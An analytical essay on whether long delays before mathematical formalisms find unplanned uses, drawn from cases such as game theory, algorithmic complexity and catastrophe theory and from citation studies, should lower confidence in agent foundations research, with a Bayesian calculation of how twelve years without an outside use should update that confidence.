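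1. A tournament of 1,024 players has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 games. Record each result as one bit, in a fixed order. Every string of 523,776 bits then describes one tournament, and at least one of these strings is incompressible. Take that tournament.
2. Suppose it contains a transitive group of 22. Write down the names of those players in order of rank. A name takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the list takes 220 bits.
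3. The ranking now determines the results of all games within the group. There are 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 of these, so delete their bits from the record.
4. The list and the shortened record together still describe the whole tournament, but they are 11 bits shorter than the original string. This contradicts the choice of an incompressible tournament, so the group of 22 cannot exist.

In general, listing *v* players takes *v*⌈log *n*⌉ bits and saves *v*(*v* − 1)/2. The two are equal when *v* is 1 + 2⌈log *n*⌉, and any larger group would make the description shorter than the original. With 21 players among 1,024, both are 210 bits.

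The argument above omits the instructions that a program in a general-purpose language needs to turn the new description back into a tournament, and 11 bits are not enough to hold them. If the instructions took 500 bits, the argument would give the stated bound only for tournaments of about 2⁵⁰⁰ players or more. This is why Li and Vitányi first claim the theorem only "from some *n* onwards". In a footnote they remove the restriction by measuring complexity in a special language that only decodes descriptions of this kind. The count of strings and programs works in any language, so the theorem then holds for every *n*. Bauwens and colleagues make the same repair to the version in Li and Vitányi's textbook, which leaves out the length of the instructions.

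The answer for 1,024 players is between 10 and 21. The lower limit follows from an argument in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) that needs no complexity theory. If we take 1,023 of the players and choose any one of them, at least 511 of the other 1,022 either all beat that player or all lost to that player. We keep 511 of those, choose one of them and repeat. The group sizes are 1,023, 511, 255 and so on down to 1, so we choose ten players, who form a transitive group.

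### Whether such proofs only restate counting arguments

The repair to the tournament proof also gives critics their strongest evidence, because once the special language is in place, we can drop complexity altogether and count. There are at most 2²²⁰ ranked lists of 22 players, and each list is consistent with 2^(523,776 − 231) tournaments. So at most one tournament in 2¹¹ (2,048) contains a transitive group of 22. This proves the theorem and also shows that almost every tournament satisfies the bound. Bauwens and colleagues call the proof by compression "a counting argument in disguise".

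The theorem was not new either. Paul Erdős and Leo Moser (not the Moser of the local lemma) published it in 1964, before Kolmogorov's paper. Their bound, 1 + ⌊2 log *n*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, is slightly better for some numbers of players. For 1,000 players it gives 20, while the compression proof gives 21.

Li and Vitányi concede that their arguments can often be turned into counting arguments, and *Randomness*, a survey of the field, suggests that this may always be possible. Li and Vitányi defend their method on practical grounds. A proof by counting has to deal with all inputs at once, because nobody can point to a typical one, whereas a proof by compression fixes a single incompressible string and looks for a regularity that would shorten it. Such a string certainly exists, even though nobody can exhibit it. In his lecture slides *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*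 (2011), Alexander Shen described complexity both as "a powerful tool" and as "just a way to reformulate arguments".

Results on the limits of computation support the defence. Maass's first proof of a result about rearranging matrices on one tape did not use complexity and was cumbersome. The version he later published with Georg Schnitger used complexity and was much easier to follow. Li and Vitányi's work on formal languages includes the first general technique for telling apart two standard classes of language, which researchers had previously separated one example at a time. But researchers did not always need the new method. In 1987 Maass, Schnitger and Endre Szemerédi used ordinary combinatorial arguments to settle a well-known question about two tapes.

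Some combinatorial proofs are also hard to translate back into counting. One of them is for the Loomis-Whitney inequality. Take a finite set of points in three dimensions and look at the shadows it casts on three perpendicular walls. The square of the number of points is at most the product of the sizes of the three shadows. A block of 2 × 2 × 2 points, for example, has shadows of 4 points each, and 8² = 4 × 4 × 4. Bauwens and colleagues derive the inequality from a similar one about complexity:

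2*C*(*x*, *y*, *z*) ≤ *C*(*x*, *y*) + *C*(*x*, *z*) + *C*(*y*, *z*) + a small error.

They apply it to an incompressible list of *N* points from the set. The main terms grow in proportion to *N* but the error grows only like log *N*, so the error becomes negligible as the list gets longer. According to *Kolmogorov complexity as a combinatorial tool* (2024), this proof is difficult to translate because it repeatedly uses a formula in which the complexity of *x* and *y* together is roughly the complexity of *x* plus the complexity of *y* when *x* is already known. The formula holds only in optimal languages, so the trick of switching to a special decoder does not work.

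Bauwens and colleagues also mention a game about combining the opinions of several advisers, where the only known proof of the combinatorial result uses complexity. The bound from complexity grows like *t*^(1/2), while standard tools from learning theory give *t*^(2/3). This answers the claim that complexity adds nothing to combinatorics, but it is one example, and the proof gives neither explicit constants nor an efficient way to combine the opinions. For the tournament theorem itself, the critics are right, and the 26-year lag is how long it took to find a convenient new proof of a known result. The uses in computing are a better example of a theory that proved fruitful.

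### The field in the mid-1970s

Between 1974 and 1976, algorithmic complexity was ten to twelve years old and had already done well on one of its planned uses, defining random sequences. In 1919 Richard von Mises had tried to base probability on such sequences. He required that the proportion of ones settle towards a limit, and that no gambler be able to change that proportion by choosing which places to bet on. But he could not say exactly which methods of choosing were allowed. Alonzo Church proposed allowing the computable ones, but Jean Ville found that sequences meeting this standard could still violate ordinary laws of chance. Per Martin-Löf worked on the problem while visiting Kolmogorov in 1964 and 1965, and in 1966 he published a definition that avoids these difficulties. Roughly, a sequence is random if it passes every statistical test that a computer could carry out.

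Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, published in 1974, was a different kind of success. It states that for any sound formal system of mathematics there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above *L*, although all but finitely many strings do. If the system could prove such statements for every *L*, a short program could search through all its proofs until it found one showing that some string has complexity above a billion, and then print that string. The program would only have to contain the rules of the system and the number one billion, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because no program that short can print a string with complexity above a billion.

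This theorem could count as an unplanned use in logic, since it is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and logic was not among the aims that Li and Vitányi attribute to the inventors. Counting it would cut the lag to ten years. But it is weaker evidence of the theory's value to outsiders than Paul's proof is, because one of the inventors proved it about the quantity he had defined.

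Few people worked on the subject. Li and Vitányi's history of the years up to 1975 mentions about ten contributors, including the inventors, but it doesn't list everyone. Zvonkin and Levin thank several others around Kolmogorov in Moscow in their 1970 survey. Much of the work went into improving the definition. Leonid Levin in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975 separately introduced the version now standard for many purposes, in which no valid program is the beginning of another.

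The theory had almost no practical use, partly because no program can compute the complexity of every string, which follows from much the same argument as Chaitin's. Statisticians could still borrow the idea. In 1978, when the theory was 14 years old, Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing between models of data by how briefly each lets one describe the data, but this was a version of Solomonoff's original aim.

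### How close a match it is for agent foundations

Algorithmic complexity resembles agent foundations more than game theory does, mainly because few people worked on it and no army or industry was waiting for the results. Its subject matter is also closer, since Solomonoff wanted to know how an ideal reasoner should learn from evidence. Agent foundations researchers criticise his theory, among others, for placing the reasoner outside the world it reasons about. Researchers in both fields define ideals that no real computer could fully carry out, and hope the definitions will make practical methods easier to understand.

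This case also fits the first step of the lag argument better than game theory does. Twelve years after it began, game theory had enthusiastic users in military research. Algorithmic complexity was the same age in 1976, and with the possible exception of Chaitin's theorem, it had little use outside the small group developing it. Paul's proof came three years later.

But the field had advantages that make its success less surprising. Three people with different aims had converged on the same definition, and a theorem showed that the remaining choice of language made only a limited difference. Agent foundations, by contrast, has several topics, and its supporters do not agree on what would count as success. Kolmogorov was also one of the most famous mathematicians in the world, and Solomonoff's work received little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968. Even so, ideas spread slowly.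 Barzdin's paper did not reach the researchers who later worked on limits on computation, Paul's 1979 paper did not circulate widely, and Paul, Seiferas and Simon wrote theirs partly to promote the method. Ideas from a programme that keeps its results private are likely to spread even more slowly.

The new users also came from a nearby field. The definition of algorithmic complexity was already about computers and programs, so theorists who studied running time could apply it with very little extra mathematics. Biologists, by contrast, had to replace the players and payoffs of game theory before they could use it. If agent foundations follows the same pattern as algorithmic complexity, its first outside users are more likely to be logicians, probability theorists or theoretical computer scientists than engineers building AI systems.

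Algorithmic complexity showed modest signs of promise several years before Paul's proof. Martin-Löf had settled a question that von Mises raised almost half a century earlier, and other mathematicians could check his answer without accepting Kolmogorov's views on information. By 1974, Claus-Peter Schnorr, Donald Loveland, Thomas Cover and others who had not invented the theory were extending it. These signs were modest because they came from theorists who found the subject interesting, not from people who needed it for something else.

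## How common long delays are, and how many formalisms never paid off

People who cite game theory and algorithmic complexity to show that success can be slow already know that both succeeded. To judge whether a slow start is a bad sign, we also need to know how many formalisms started slowly and never became useful. People who collect examples of unplanned uses have seldom looked for failures, and the large statistical studies of delay count papers and patents rather than formalisms.

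### The seven cases in *Nature*

Rowlett's 2011 collection covers several centuries of mathematics. Besides the quaternions and the geometry behind general relativity, it includes these cases:

| Mathematics | Starting point | Later use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Kepler's conjecture, 1611 | Modem signals, 1970s | About 360 years |
| Topology | Euler's proof about the bridges of Königsberg, 1735 | DNA, robotics and brain scans, from the 1990s | About 255 years |
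| Law of large numbers | Jakob Bernoulli's book, 1713 | Insurance, eighteenth century | Under 90 years |
| Hilbert space | First decade of the 1900s | Quantum mechanics, 1920s | About 20 years |
| Parrondo's paradox | 1996 | Models of epidemics and share prices, still under investigation in 2011 | No settled use after 15 years |

The longest lag, 360 years, is also the most doubtful. Kepler conjectured that the way greengrocers stack oranges packs spheres as tightly as possible. In the 1970s the engineer Gordon Lang built a modem that treated each signal as the centre of a sphere, with room inside for noise, so packing the spheres more tightly let him send more information. But Lang used a packing in eight dimensions, and nobody proved Kepler's three-dimensional conjecture until 1998. So the modem did not depend on the answer to Kepler's question, and the 360 years measure only how long people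 had been asking questions of that kind.

Some of the seven also had planned uses from the start, and only their later uses were unplanned. Probability theory helped gamblers work out their odds, and Fourier series, which are sums of sine and cosine waves, described vibrating strings and the flow of heat. Topology, the study of shapes without regard to distance, is a better example of mathematics that people pursued for centuries without expecting it to be useful.

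Rowlett explained on The Aperiodical, a mathematics website, how he found the cases. The mathematicians he spoke to kept defending curiosity-driven research with the same three examples: number theory in cryptography, logic in computing and complex numbers in fluid mechanics. He worried that such a short list would not convince people, so he put out a call for more. The repetition may mean that striking cases are scarce, or only that mathematicians retell the stories they have heard. Rowlett did not need to know which, since a few surprises were enough for his case against predicting impact, but the lag argument depends on how common such surprises are.

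### The selection effect and the reply to it

In the LessWrong post *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) wrote that he found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his research. An anonymous reader who does not work on AI safety objected that "you only ever hear about the cool math stuff that becomes useful later on," because those stories are interesting and the rest is forgotten. The reader believes that the vast majority of pure mathematics will never have a practical application.

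The critic also thinks the success stories lead people to trust elegance too much. Physicists have found short, elegant rules that describe the world very well, but infinitely many other short, elegant rules describe nothing. A theory's elegance is therefore poor evidence that it fits its subject.

The choice of fields creates another selection effect. Altair had compared agent foundations to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and others developed largely without experiments. The critic replied that computation may be unique in how neatly people formalised it, and that other intuitive ideas, such as consciousness, have been hard to formalise. Anyone who reasons from computation to agency is assuming that agency also formalises well. The critic quoted the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had once argued that searching for a simple law worked for the motion of the planets but might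 produce only elegant, unrealistic equations for what makes people happy. Ngo joined the discussion to say that he had since changed his mind, and now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

The critic is right about the bias in the stories, but offers no count to support "the vast majority". The point about fields would matter even with such a count, because a success rate for formalisms in physics and computing might not apply to formalisms about agents.

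Another reader, aysja, accepted the selection effect but replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and nobody concludes that experimental science is hopeless. A low success rate also doesn't measure how much the successes are worth. aysja thinks that reasoning from first principles has produced a very large share of scientific progress, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments on relativity, so the rare successes may justify the failures.

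This is a good answer to people who dismiss mathematical research because most of it fails. But it does not support the lag argument's third step, which is about how likely a young formalism is to succeed, not how valuable success would be. Whether the successes pay for the failures also depends on numbers that neither side supplies. Suppose each formalism costs $1 million to develop and funders cannot tell the good ones from the bad. If one in a hundred succeeds, a success must be worth at least $100 million to cover the cost. If one in ten thousand succeeds, it must be worth at least $10 billion. Turing machines might be worth that much, but aysja's list contains some of the greatest successes in the history of science, and a typical success may be closer in value to a convenient new proof of a known theorem about tournaments.

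The critic had a separate reply to the comparison with experiments. Scientists discard most hypotheses because observations contradict them, which is how science is supposed to work. Observations can't contradict a theory that makes no testable predictions, and its theorems remain valid even if they describe nothing real. If so, people can keep working much longer on a useless formalism than on a false hypothesis, and in the meantime it will look like a formalism that is merely slow to prove useful.

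### Whether the mathematics would have come anyway

Even when a theory finds a real unplanned use, developing it early may have helped little. In an unsigned comment on Plus, an online mathematics magazine, a reader objects that people who make the usual argument assume nobody would have developed the mathematics when it was needed. The reader adds that mathematicians who had worked on the problems of their own day would presumably have solved those faster. On this view, the benefit of having the mathematics early is only the time it saves later, minus whatever its inventors could have done instead.

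The objection is strong where later users needed little of the theory. Biologists at first took little more than vocabulary from game theory, so they might have managed without the 1944 book. Three people discovered algorithmic complexity independently, which also supports the objection because it suggests that someone would have found the definition before long anyway.

The objection is much weaker when the user adopts a large body of finished work. Einstein would have lost time inventing the tensor calculus himself. Lang was gathering all the mathematics he could find for his modems, and the geometer Donald Coxeter helped him understand it. Rowlett wrote on The Aperiodical that the modern applications of topology rely on 250 years of pure research. Each application probably needs only part of that research, but an engineer in the 1990s could hardly have known which part to recreate.

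### Two formalisms that disappointed

Many people had great hopes for catastrophe theory and general system theory in the twentieth century, and many of them were disappointed. These are only two of the many theories that a comparison should include but that lists of successes leave out.

The French mathematician René Thom published his main book on catastrophe theory in 1972. The theory is about systems that change suddenly although the conditions acting on them change smoothly. It covers systems that settle at a minimum of some smooth function, and its central theorem shows that with up to four controlling conditions, only seven basic types of sudden change typically occur. In one of them, the cusp, there are two controls, *a* and *b*, and the state *x* settles where

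*x*³ − *ax* − *b* = 0.

Suppose *a* is 3 and *b* rises slowly from −3. The state increases gradually until *b* reaches 2, where the state jumps from −1 to 2. If *b* then falls, the state stays on the upper branch until *b* reaches −2, where the state drops from 1 to −2.

Many sudden changes seem to fit this picture. Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, applied it to frightened dogs that suddenly attack, stock market crashes and prison riots, and popularised it in *Scientific American* in 1976. A year later, in the *Nature* paper *Claims and Accomplishments of Applied Catastrophe Theory*, Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued that the applications to biology and the social sciences rested on faulty reasoning and far-fetched assumptions, and had achieved almost nothing. The theorem itself was sound, but the modellers had little reason to think that a dog's mood or a stock market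 settles at the minimum of a smooth function with two controls.

Catastrophe theory did succeed in optics. In the same years, Michael Berry and other physicists used it to classify the bright patterns that form where light rays bunch together, like those on the floor of a swimming pool. They knew from the physics that the theorem's assumptions held there.

General system theory is closer to a complete disappointment. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy set it out in English in 1950, hoping to find laws that apply to systems of every kind, whatever their parts. He pointed out, for example, that the same growth equations can describe a bacterial colony, a human population and the number of publications in a science. In the mid-1950s he founded a society for the subject with the economist Kenneth Boulding, the physiologist Ralph Gerard and the mathematician Anatol Rapoport. The theory's vocabulary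 spread into management, psychiatry and ecology, but no body of general laws followed. In 1976 David Berlinski attacked systems analysis and related mathematical methods in his book *On Systems Analysis*.

The next table compares these two at about age ten with the two successes.

| Formalism | Age ten | Users outside the founding group | Results that others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory (1944) | 1954 | Many, especially in military research | Theorems on the value and equilibria of games |
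| General system theory (1950) | 1960 | Many, in several sciences | Few of its own |
| Algorithmic complexity (1964) | 1974 | Almost none | A definition of random sequences and an incompleteness theorem |
| Catastrophe theory (1972) | 1982 | Many, though critics had discredited much of the work in social science | The classification theorem and its use in optics |

A ranking of these formalisms by number of outside users would have put algorithmic complexity last, below two theories that disappointed. This weakens the case for treating outside adoption as an early sign of success, because people can adopt a vocabulary without getting results from it. Criticism would not have separated the successes from the disappointments either. Nine years after the 1944 book on game theory, Hurwicz was asking what had happened to the theory, and Zahler and Sussmann attacked catastrophe theory five years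 after Thom's book.

Checkable results would have been a better guide. A careful reader in 1960 could have noticed that general system theory had produced few results that specialists in any field needed. For catastrophe theory, a reader would have had to check for each application whether the user had grounds for the theorem's assumptions. Zahler and Sussmann did this for biology and the social sciences, and the physicists' work passed the same check. But this rule comes from four cases whose outcomes we already know, so it has not been fairly tested.

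Experts have also dismissed formalisms that later proved useful. Peter Guthrie Tait, who championed quaternions after Hamilton's death, and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, agreed to use quaternions wherever they were useful in their 1867 physics textbook, but the finished book never used them. According to McCartney and Mann in Rowlett's collection, twentieth-century mathematicians generally regarded quaternions as a beautiful but impractical footnote until programmers needed them for computer graphics. A list of failed formalisms drawn up in 1950 would probably have included them.

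### Papers that waited for recognition

Bibliometricians, who study science by counting papers and citations, can avoid relying on hand-picked stories by examining millions of papers at once. In 2004, Anthony van Raan introduced the term "Sleeping Beauty" for a paper that goes largely unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts attention. Early counts of Sleeping Beauties depended on how long researchers required a paper to go unnoticed and how many citations they required it to receive afterward.

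Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced these cut-offs with a score that they could calculate for any paper. They drew a straight line from the paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year, and added up how far it fell below the line in each year between:

*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max{1, *c*ₜ}.

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0. A paper that nobody cites until its tenth year, when it receives 20 citations, scores 90. If the same 20 citations come in the fiftieth year, it scores 490.

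Ke and colleagues calculated the score for 22.4 million papers in the sciences and social sciences from 1900 to 2011. They found no gap in scores between ordinary papers and Sleeping Beauties, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Chance does not explain the highest scores. When they shuffled the citations among physics papers, preserving chronological order, no paper scored above 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

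Long delays can be "not exceptional" and still be uncommon. A score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, and a paper that nobody cites until it receives eight citations in its tenth year already scores 36. The top 1,000 papers, about one in 22,000 of those cited, score at least 318. A paper that nobody cited for 29 years, as long as game theory took to become useful in biology, would need about 23 citations in the following year to score that high. Such scores are more common among old papers, because a paper published in 2005 could not have gone uncited for 29 years by 2011.

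The top 1,000 papers also differ in who cites them, with about 80% receiving at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This fits the idea, suggested by Rowlett's histories, that a neglected paper often starts to attract citations when another field discovers it. But the later researchers do not always use the paper's theory. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group drew few citations for about 30 years, until Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used the social network it described as a test case for finding communities in networks, and later researchers mostly used the network as a benchmark.

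The date of awakening can also differ greatly from the date of first use. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, an early statement of principal component analysis, woke in 2002 by this measure. Statisticians had been using the technique for decades by then, usually without citing Pearson. Of the fifteen papers with the highest scores, thirteen woke between 1994 and 2007. Unrelated papers would be unlikely to cluster this closely, so part of the effect may come from something they shared, such as the growth of materials research or of the citation database.

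Mathematics, like physics and chemistry, was among the fields with the most Sleeping Beauties. However, Ke and colleagues counted each field's share of the highest-scoring papers, which depends partly on how many papers the field publishes. They also excluded papers with no citations, which removed 12.8 million of the 35.2 million papers in their database, or 36%. Some of these were too recent to have been cited, but the rest include the papers we would most need to count, those that never gained attention.

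Van Raan found in 2004, as he recalled in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), that a paper's probability of waking after a deep sleep, with almost no citations, declines rapidly as the sleep gets longer. The decline follows a power law, so each doubling of the sleep's length reduces the probability by the same factor. The length mattered less for papers that drew some citations while they slept. If formalisms behave like papers, a long sleep is more worrying when almost nobody cites the work during it. But Ke and colleagues criticised the early studies, including van Raan's, for small samples and arbitrary definitions.

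Applied research can also go unrecognized for a long time. More than half of the Sleeping Beauties that van Raan identified in physics, chemistry, and engineering and computer science were application-oriented, according to *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016). In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), he and his colleagues found evidence that the time before such papers are cited in patents was getting shorter.

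### Novel papers take longer, but usually not decades

A defender of agent foundations might say that average papers are the wrong comparison, because the programme is unusually original. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) compared original papers with others among about 660,000 research articles from 2001. A paper counted as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and it scored higher if the two journals had little in common. Only 11% of the papers cited such a pair. Papers that scored in the top 1% of their field were classed as highly novel. The study tracked citations for 15 years.

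Highly novel papers were riskier than papers with no new pairs. Their odds of ending up in the most cited tenth, rather than the middle of the distribution, were 18% higher, and their odds of ending up in the least cited tenth were 15% higher. Their odds of being in the top 1% were 57% higher. This supports aysja's claim that unusual work can justify a higher rate of failure, but the chance of reaching the top 1% is still small. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance.

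Highly novel papers succeeded mostly in other fields. Their odds of being among the most cited there were 95% higher than those of papers with no new pairs, but they had no significant advantage in their own fields. When Wang and colleagues counted only the first year or two of citations, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1%. From the fourth year on, they were more likely to be, and their advantage kept growing. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a significant advantage.

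These results support the idea that original work takes longer to find users, and finds them in other fields. But the delay is a matter of years, and at twelve years both groups of novel papers had overtaken the rest. The study stopped after 15 years, so it could not have found a lag like the 26 or 29 years in the earlier histories. A new pair of journals is also a rough measure of a new idea. One of the paper's examples, a method for imaging brain tissue, combined two existing instruments and was quite unlike a new mathematical theory.

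The sample also has a selection effect. To avoid trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair of journals only if another paper cited the two together within three years. Their main results therefore leave out combinations that nobody else took up, which are the nearest equivalent to a formalism without outside users. They checked that their main results did not depend on this choice, but we can still learn little from the study about ideas that had no early followers.

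### From papers to patents

Citations from other researchers do not show that anyone put an idea to practical use. In *The Dual Frontier*, Jones and Ahmadpoor (2017) instead looked for links between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They measured the distance between a patent and a paper by the number of citations it takes to get from one to the other. If a patent cites a paper directly, that paper is at distance 1. An older paper cited by that paper is at distance 2, and so on.

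About 80% of the papers with at least one citation connected to a later patent in this way, and 61% of patents connected back to a paper. The distance was usually two to four steps. Mathematics was among the most distant fields, as one would expect if mathematical ideas reach inventors through physics, engineering or computer science.

The 80% figure is a poor estimate of how much research becomes useful. If a paper and its descendants are each cited by ten others, with no overlap, the paper has 1,000 descendants three steps away. It counts as connected if a patent cites just one of its descendants, even if the inventor used nothing from the original paper. The figure also excludes papers without citations. On the other hand, patents miss many uses, because a biologist who explains animal fights or a mathematician who finds a new proof has nothing to patent. The uses that gave lags of 29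 and 26 years would appear in patent data only by accident. Citation distance also doesn't measure delay, because an idea can pass through four papers in five years or take fifty years to be cited once.

### The number that nobody has

None of these studies gives the share of all formalisms that are ever put to an unplanned use. To estimate it, somebody would have to list new formalisms as they appear, before anyone knows which will succeed, and follow all of them for decades. A historian could approximate this by tracing every new formalism in the mathematical journals of 1950 to the present, including those that were soon abandoned.

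Such a study would be hard to do. The historian would have to decide whether game theory is one formalism or several, and how much a formalism can change before it becomes a new one. Counting papers instead wouldn't solve the problem, because a formalism can flourish even if most papers about it go unread. The historian would also need a second figure, the share of eventual successes that had no unplanned use at age twelve, because the third step of the lag argument depends on it. Until somebody produces both figures, Rowlett's seven histories are equally compatible with half of all formalisms finding an unplanned use and with only one in ten thousand doing so.

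## How much twelve years without an outside use should lower confidence

A reader who guesses what share of formalisms are fruitful, and how quickly the fruitful ones find an unplanned use, can calculate how far twelve years without such a use should lower their confidence. The calculation can show what someone has to believe to excuse the lack of uses, and what else follows from that belief, but it can't settle whether agent foundations is fruitful.

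### The formula

The calculation needs three quantities:

- *p* is the chance, judged at the start, that a formalism is fruitful, which for this purpose means that it will find an unplanned use sooner or later.
- *t* is the formalism's age in years.
- *F*(*t*) is the share of fruitful formalisms that have found their first unplanned use by age *t*. It starts at 0 and climbs towards 1.

Imagine 1,000 formalisms, of which 200 are fruitful and 800 are barren, so *p* is 20%. Suppose that a third of the fruitful ones, 66 to be exact, find a use within twelve years. That leaves 134 fruitful formalisms without a use, along with all 800 barren ones. If all we know about a formalism is that it has had no use by age twelve, it is one of these 934, and the chance that it is fruitful is 134/934, or about 14%. In symbols, the chance after *t* years without a use is

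*p*(1 − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *pF*(*t*)).

The numerator is the number of formalisms that will prove useful but haven't yet. The denominator is the number of all formalisms except those that have already proved useful.

The lag argument's third step is that a young formalism's lack of uses is weak evidence against it. For a twelve-year-old formalism, this means that *F*(12), the share of fruitful formalisms that find a use by age twelve, is small. If *F*(12) is only 5%, the chance that the formalism is fruitful falls from 20% to 19.2%, which hardly matters. If *F*(12) is 90%, the chance falls to 2.4%. It never rises, whatever *F* is, so a long wait cannot count in a formalism's favour.

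### Three assumed lags

To calculate with the formula, we need a shape for *F*. The simplest is the exponential, under which a fruitful formalism that has not yet been used has the same chance of a first use each year, however many years have passed. Then *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean lag. The table uses this shape with *p* at 20%. The 20% and the three mean lags are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for agent foundations.

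| Mean lag | Fruitful formalisms with a use by year 12 | Chance of being fruitful after 12 years without a use | Chance of a first use in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| 30 years | 33% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 60 years | 18% | 17.0% | 1.4% |

The last column is the chance that the formalism is fruitful, multiplied by the chance that a fruitful one is first used within five years. With a mean lag of 30 years, this is 14.4% × 15.4%, or 2.2%.

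If we assume a longer lag, the lack of uses so far is weaker evidence against the formalism, but an early payoff is also less likely. With a mean lag of 60 years, twelve years without a use lower confidence in the formalism by only three percentage points, but the chance that a use will turn up in the next five years is only 1.4%. Assuming a shorter lag does not raise that chance much. With *p* at 20% and exponential lags, it peaks at about 2.9%, when the mean lag is around 13 years.

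Long lags also make a mistaken belief that a theory will prove useful slow to correct. The chance falls from 20% to 10% after about 8 years without a use if the mean lag is 10 years, after about 24 years if it is 30, and after about 49 years if it is 60.

How confident someone should be now depends more on the chance they started with than on the lag. If the mean lag is 30 years, twelve years without an outside use should lower an enthusiast's estimate from 50% to 40% and a sceptic's from 1% to 0.7%, which does little to narrow their disagreement.

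Someone who doesn't know which mean lag is right can divide their belief among several. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* does this for a different question, when developers will build AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. It gives starting weights to several models, including 10% to the possibility that this will never happen, and then shifts weight towards the models that gave the failure so far the highest probability. If we give the three mean lags in the table equal starting weight, twelve years without an outside use lowers the chance that the formalism is fruitful to 13.0%. The wait also makes a long lag more likely if the formalism is fruitful, raising the weight on the 60-year lag from 33% to 46%.

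### The letter in the desk

The same arithmetic applies to any search for something that may not be there. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that it is in a desk with eight drawers, with each drawer equally likely. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing.

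| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With each empty drawer, the chance of finding the letter at all goes down, while the chance of finding it in the next drawer goes up. One student saw why by treating the 20% as two more places where the letter could be. That makes ten equally likely places at the start and six after four empty drawers. Four of those six are drawers, so the chance that the letter is in the desk is 4/6, and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/6.

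Falk and her colleagues gave 61 students and school pupils two problems each, one about the overall chance and the other about the next try. Only 12 people correctly said whether each chance should rise or fall, and nobody got all the numbers right. In about two thirds of the answers, people held something constant that should have changed. Some did not change the overall chance. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" one of them wrote. Others kept each drawer at 10%, which gave them 70%, 40% and 10% for the desk after one, four and seven empty drawers, when the correct figures are 78%, 67% and 33%.

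A funder would be wrong to keep the chance that a formalism will prove useful at 20% after twelve years without a use. It would also be a mistake to subtract the probability that a use would have appeared in those years without rescaling the remaining probabilities. With a 30-year mean lag, this gives 13.4%, when the formula gives 14.4%. The error is small here because most of the original probability was on the formalism never proving useful. It would be much larger for an enthusiast who started out thinking the formalism would very probably prove useful.

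Falk and colleagues made the missing 20% concrete by redrawing the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. This helped people with the desk problem, and 68 of 109 students in one survey solved the second of the two versions they saw. But none of the 109 solved the next problem, which had the same structure but was about waiting for a bus that might have stopped running for the night. Waiting for a formalism to prove useful is more like the bus problem than the desk problem.

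Defenders of agent foundations can't assume that each year without a use makes success in the next year more likely. In the desk example, the chance of success rises after each failure only because the search has an end. Suppose instead that an absent-minded professor forgets which drawers she has opened and keeps choosing at random. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in her desk is 61%, and the chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 10% to 7.6%. Exponential lags work the same way, because twelve years without a use bring a formalism no nearer to its first one. With a 30-year mean lag, the chance of a first use within the next five years falls from 3.1% at the start to 2.2% after twelve years.

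Even if there were a date by which any use had to appear, the chance of one in the next few years would rise only slightly for a formalism that was unlikely to succeed in the first place. Suppose every fruitful formalism finds a use within 60 years and is equally likely to do so at any point. With *p* at 20%, the chance of a use in the next five years rises from 1.7% at the start to only 2.0% after 55 years without one. The rise is steep in the desk example because the letter was probably in the desk to begin with.

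### Estimating lags from successes

Anyone replacing the illustrative mean lags with real ones will probably start from successes with known dates, such as algorithmic complexity, which took 26 years to reach combinatorics. Lags estimated this way can be too short or too long.

Averaging the lags of only the formalisms that have already found a use leaves out the longest lags. Suppose the true mean lag is 60 years and a historian follows a group of formalisms for 50 years. Those that find a use in that time will have an average lag of about 22 years. The historian would conclude that formalisms find uses quickly, and would judge any that had not yet found one too harshly.

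Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to correct a bias of this kind. An article in *New Scientist* had used 18 solved problems to estimate when somebody would settle a famous open question in computer science, and a reader objected that the sample left out unsolved problems. Hisano and Sornette instead used 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 settled and 84 still open. Proving a conjecture is different from finding an unplanned use for a theory, but this list at least includes cases that have not succeeded yet.

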